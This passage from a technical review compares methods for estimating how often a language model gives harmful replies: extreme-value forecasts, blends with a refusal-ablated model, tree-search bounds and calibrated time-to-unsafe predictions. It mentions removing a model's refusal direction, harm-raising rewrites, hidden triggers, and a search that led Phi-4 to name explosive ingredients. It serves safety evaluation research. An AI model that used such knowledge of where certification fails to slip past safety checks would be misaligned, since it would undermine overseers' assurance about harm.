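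Mixing in the original's token probabilities keeps the weights finite, but with an equal mixture at every token, a 100-token reply can still have a weight of up to 2^100. To limit the weight to 2, a developer could instead have the original write half of the replies and the copy write the other half. But harmful replies that the copy never writes could then appear only in the original's half, so the developer would need twice the usual number of replies to rule them out.

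A certificate also needs an average over prompts. Even if the developer knew q(x) exactly for 1,000 random prompts, a type of prompt that made up 0.01% of traffic and always led to harm would probably not be among them. The method therefore reduces the number of prompts needed only if the risk is spread over many prompts. Angell and colleagues found evidence against such a spread when they had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more likely to elicit harm. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite.

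### Extrapolating to the worst query

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know about the riskiest of the next 100,000. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the riskiest queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the harm probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

ln(1/Q(n)) = C · n^(−b),

and they fit C and b to the ten highest harm probabilities in the test. For example, suppose that one query in 100 exceeds a harm probability of 10^−8, and one in 1,000 exceeds 10^−4. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^−2, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^−1. The developer would expect a query that produces harm one time in ten, without having seen any query nearly as risky.

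The formula comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many kinds of random samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They tested the formula on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with the 5% that a certificate allows.

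Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute without sampling. When they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word, the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. Estimating harm probabilities this way took 100 to 500 replies per query, so the method needs fewer queries but not necessarily fewer replies.

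The fit fails if the riskiest queries belong to a type that is absent from the test. In the earlier service where one user in 100,000 sends prompt B, no curve fitted to the other prompts' harm probabilities would predict B's. Ten points are also few for choosing a curve, and Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for their forecasts. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave for later work the case where users adapt to the model.

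Angell and colleagues predict the worst harm probability among new queries without choosing a curve. If a share F of the tested queries have a harm probability of at most τ, they estimate the probability that n new queries all stay at or below τ as F^n. This worked well when they used 30% of about 7,700 rewritten requests to predict the rest. But once τ reaches the highest harm probability among the tested queries, F is 1, so the estimated chance that any new query exceeds τ is zero.

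### Extrapolating from altered models

Pernice and Aranguri, in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate between two models instead. They start with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version with its refusal direction removed. At every token they blend the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. A blend setting m of 0 gives the altered model, and 1 gives the original. They found that the logarithm of the rate at which the blend complies with a harmful request is roughly a straight line:

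log(compliance rate) = a + b · m, where the rate is below 50%.

If a blend complies 10% of the time at m = 0.6 and 1% of the time at m = 0.8, the line predicts 0.1% for the original. The developer can measure the first two rates with a few hundred replies, whereas measuring a rate of about 0.1% directly would take many more.

The claimed 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model refused 100 times in a row, and tried to separate those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. This result doesn't show how accurately the method estimates the rate of harmful replies, because a method can rank prompts correctly and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten.

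It also beat importance sampling in their test, but they sampled directly from the altered model, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues use to bring an altered model closer to the original.

No theory supports the line, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings. If training has taught the original to refuse in a way that takes effect only near m = 1, the line will predict too much harm. It will predict too little if the original can give a kind of harmful reply that the altered model can't, such as one set off by a hidden trigger. The fitting procedure also adds error because it stops at the first blend with no compliant replies. With 100 replies per blend, it therefore never records a rate between zero and 1%. A blend with a true rate of 0.3% either ends the fit or enters it as 1% or more, which tends to push the forecast up.

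### Searching the tree of possible replies

Developers who can read a model's token probabilities don't have to sample at all. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. If a search has found harmful branches with total probability H and complete harmless replies with total probability S, then

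H ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 − S.

These limits are certain, with no error probability, provided that the judge is right.

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree to raise H, favouring branches that are likely and whose activations resemble those of harmful replies. Under their definition of harm, a reply with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, so the search can stop there and add the probability of all continuations to H. H is still a valid lower bound even if the search follows poor branches.

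S is much harder to raise. A reply that begins harmlessly may still turn harmful, so the search usually has to follow each harmless reply to its end, and any complete reply is very unlikely. If a reply has 200 tokens and each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 × 10^−10. To lower the upper limit to 0.0001, the search would have to classify at least 1.4 billion such replies as harmless. Sampling needs 29,956 replies to reach the same limit at 95% confidence.

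*BEAVER* computes upper and lower limits on the probability that a reply breaks the rule, always expanding the most likely unfinished reply first. No step widens the interval between the limits, but the upper limit falls only when the tool completes a reply that obeys the rule. The tool treats a prompt as verified to a given tolerance once no unfinished reply has a probability above that tolerance. This test doesn't limit the combined probability of the unfinished replies, since 10,000 of them with a probability of 0.0001 each would add up to 1.

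Nazeri and colleagues take their upper limits from ordinary sampling. These range from 0.038 to 0.284 in their tables, because the sampling is limited to 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 11 to 95 replies. Their lower limits are at most about 0.0000013. In one test, the search found an unlikely token after which Phi-4 named ingredients for an explosive. They conclude from such examples that the model cannot be certified for safety.

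That conclusion holds only if safety means that the model can never give a harmful reply. In the Phi-4 test, the proven lower limit on the probability of harm was at most about 3 × 10^−14, which is compatible with a target of one in 10,000. To check whether a prompt refutes that target for a whole service, the developer multiplies the prompt's lower limit by its share of traffic. A prompt that makes up one conversation in 1,000 would need a lower limit above 10% to refute the target. No lower limit can show that the model meets the target, because harm may lie in branches or prompts that nobody has searched.

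### Predicting the first unsafe reply

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many times a model can answer a prompt before it gives an unsafe reply. If the replies are independent and each is unsafe with probability q(x), it takes 1/q(x) replies on average to get an unsafe one. Their method predicts a number L for each new prompt, chosen so that for at least 90% of prompts the first unsafe reply should be the L-th or later.

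One method first trains a program to predict how many replies a prompt will take to produce a harmful one. It then calibrates these predictions on other prompts, using a fixed budget of replies. For each calibration prompt, a random draw decides whether to generate up to a preset number of replies or none. The method gives more weight to prompts that were less likely to be selected, and adjusts the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that produce a harmful reply earlier than predicted is at most 10%. The replies to a prompt may depend on one another, as when an attacker revises a request after each refusal, but the prompts must be drawn independently from one distribution.

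The formal guarantee is weaker than 90%, because the theorem subtracts a margin that grows with the largest weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts, weights of up to 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 18 percentage points, which leaves a guarantee of about 72%. But close to 90% of the predictions held when Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 99,000 sentence openings, using a small Llama model and a toxicity classifier as the judge.

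Even a full 90% guarantee allows 10% of replies to be harmful, since the remaining prompts could all lead to harm on the first attempt. Lowering the permitted share of failures to 0.0001 doesn't solve this, because even with the smallest possible weights, it would take about 2.1 billion calibration prompts for the margin alone to fall to 0.0001.

Each new prediction takes little compute because it needs no replies from the language model, but preparing the method takes much more. The experiment used about 30 million replies, roughly 25 million of them to train the predictor. A developer could use the predictions to decide which prompts need extra checks. However, the 90% is an average over all prompts and may not hold for those with the highest predicted L, which a developer would be most tempted to leave unchecked.
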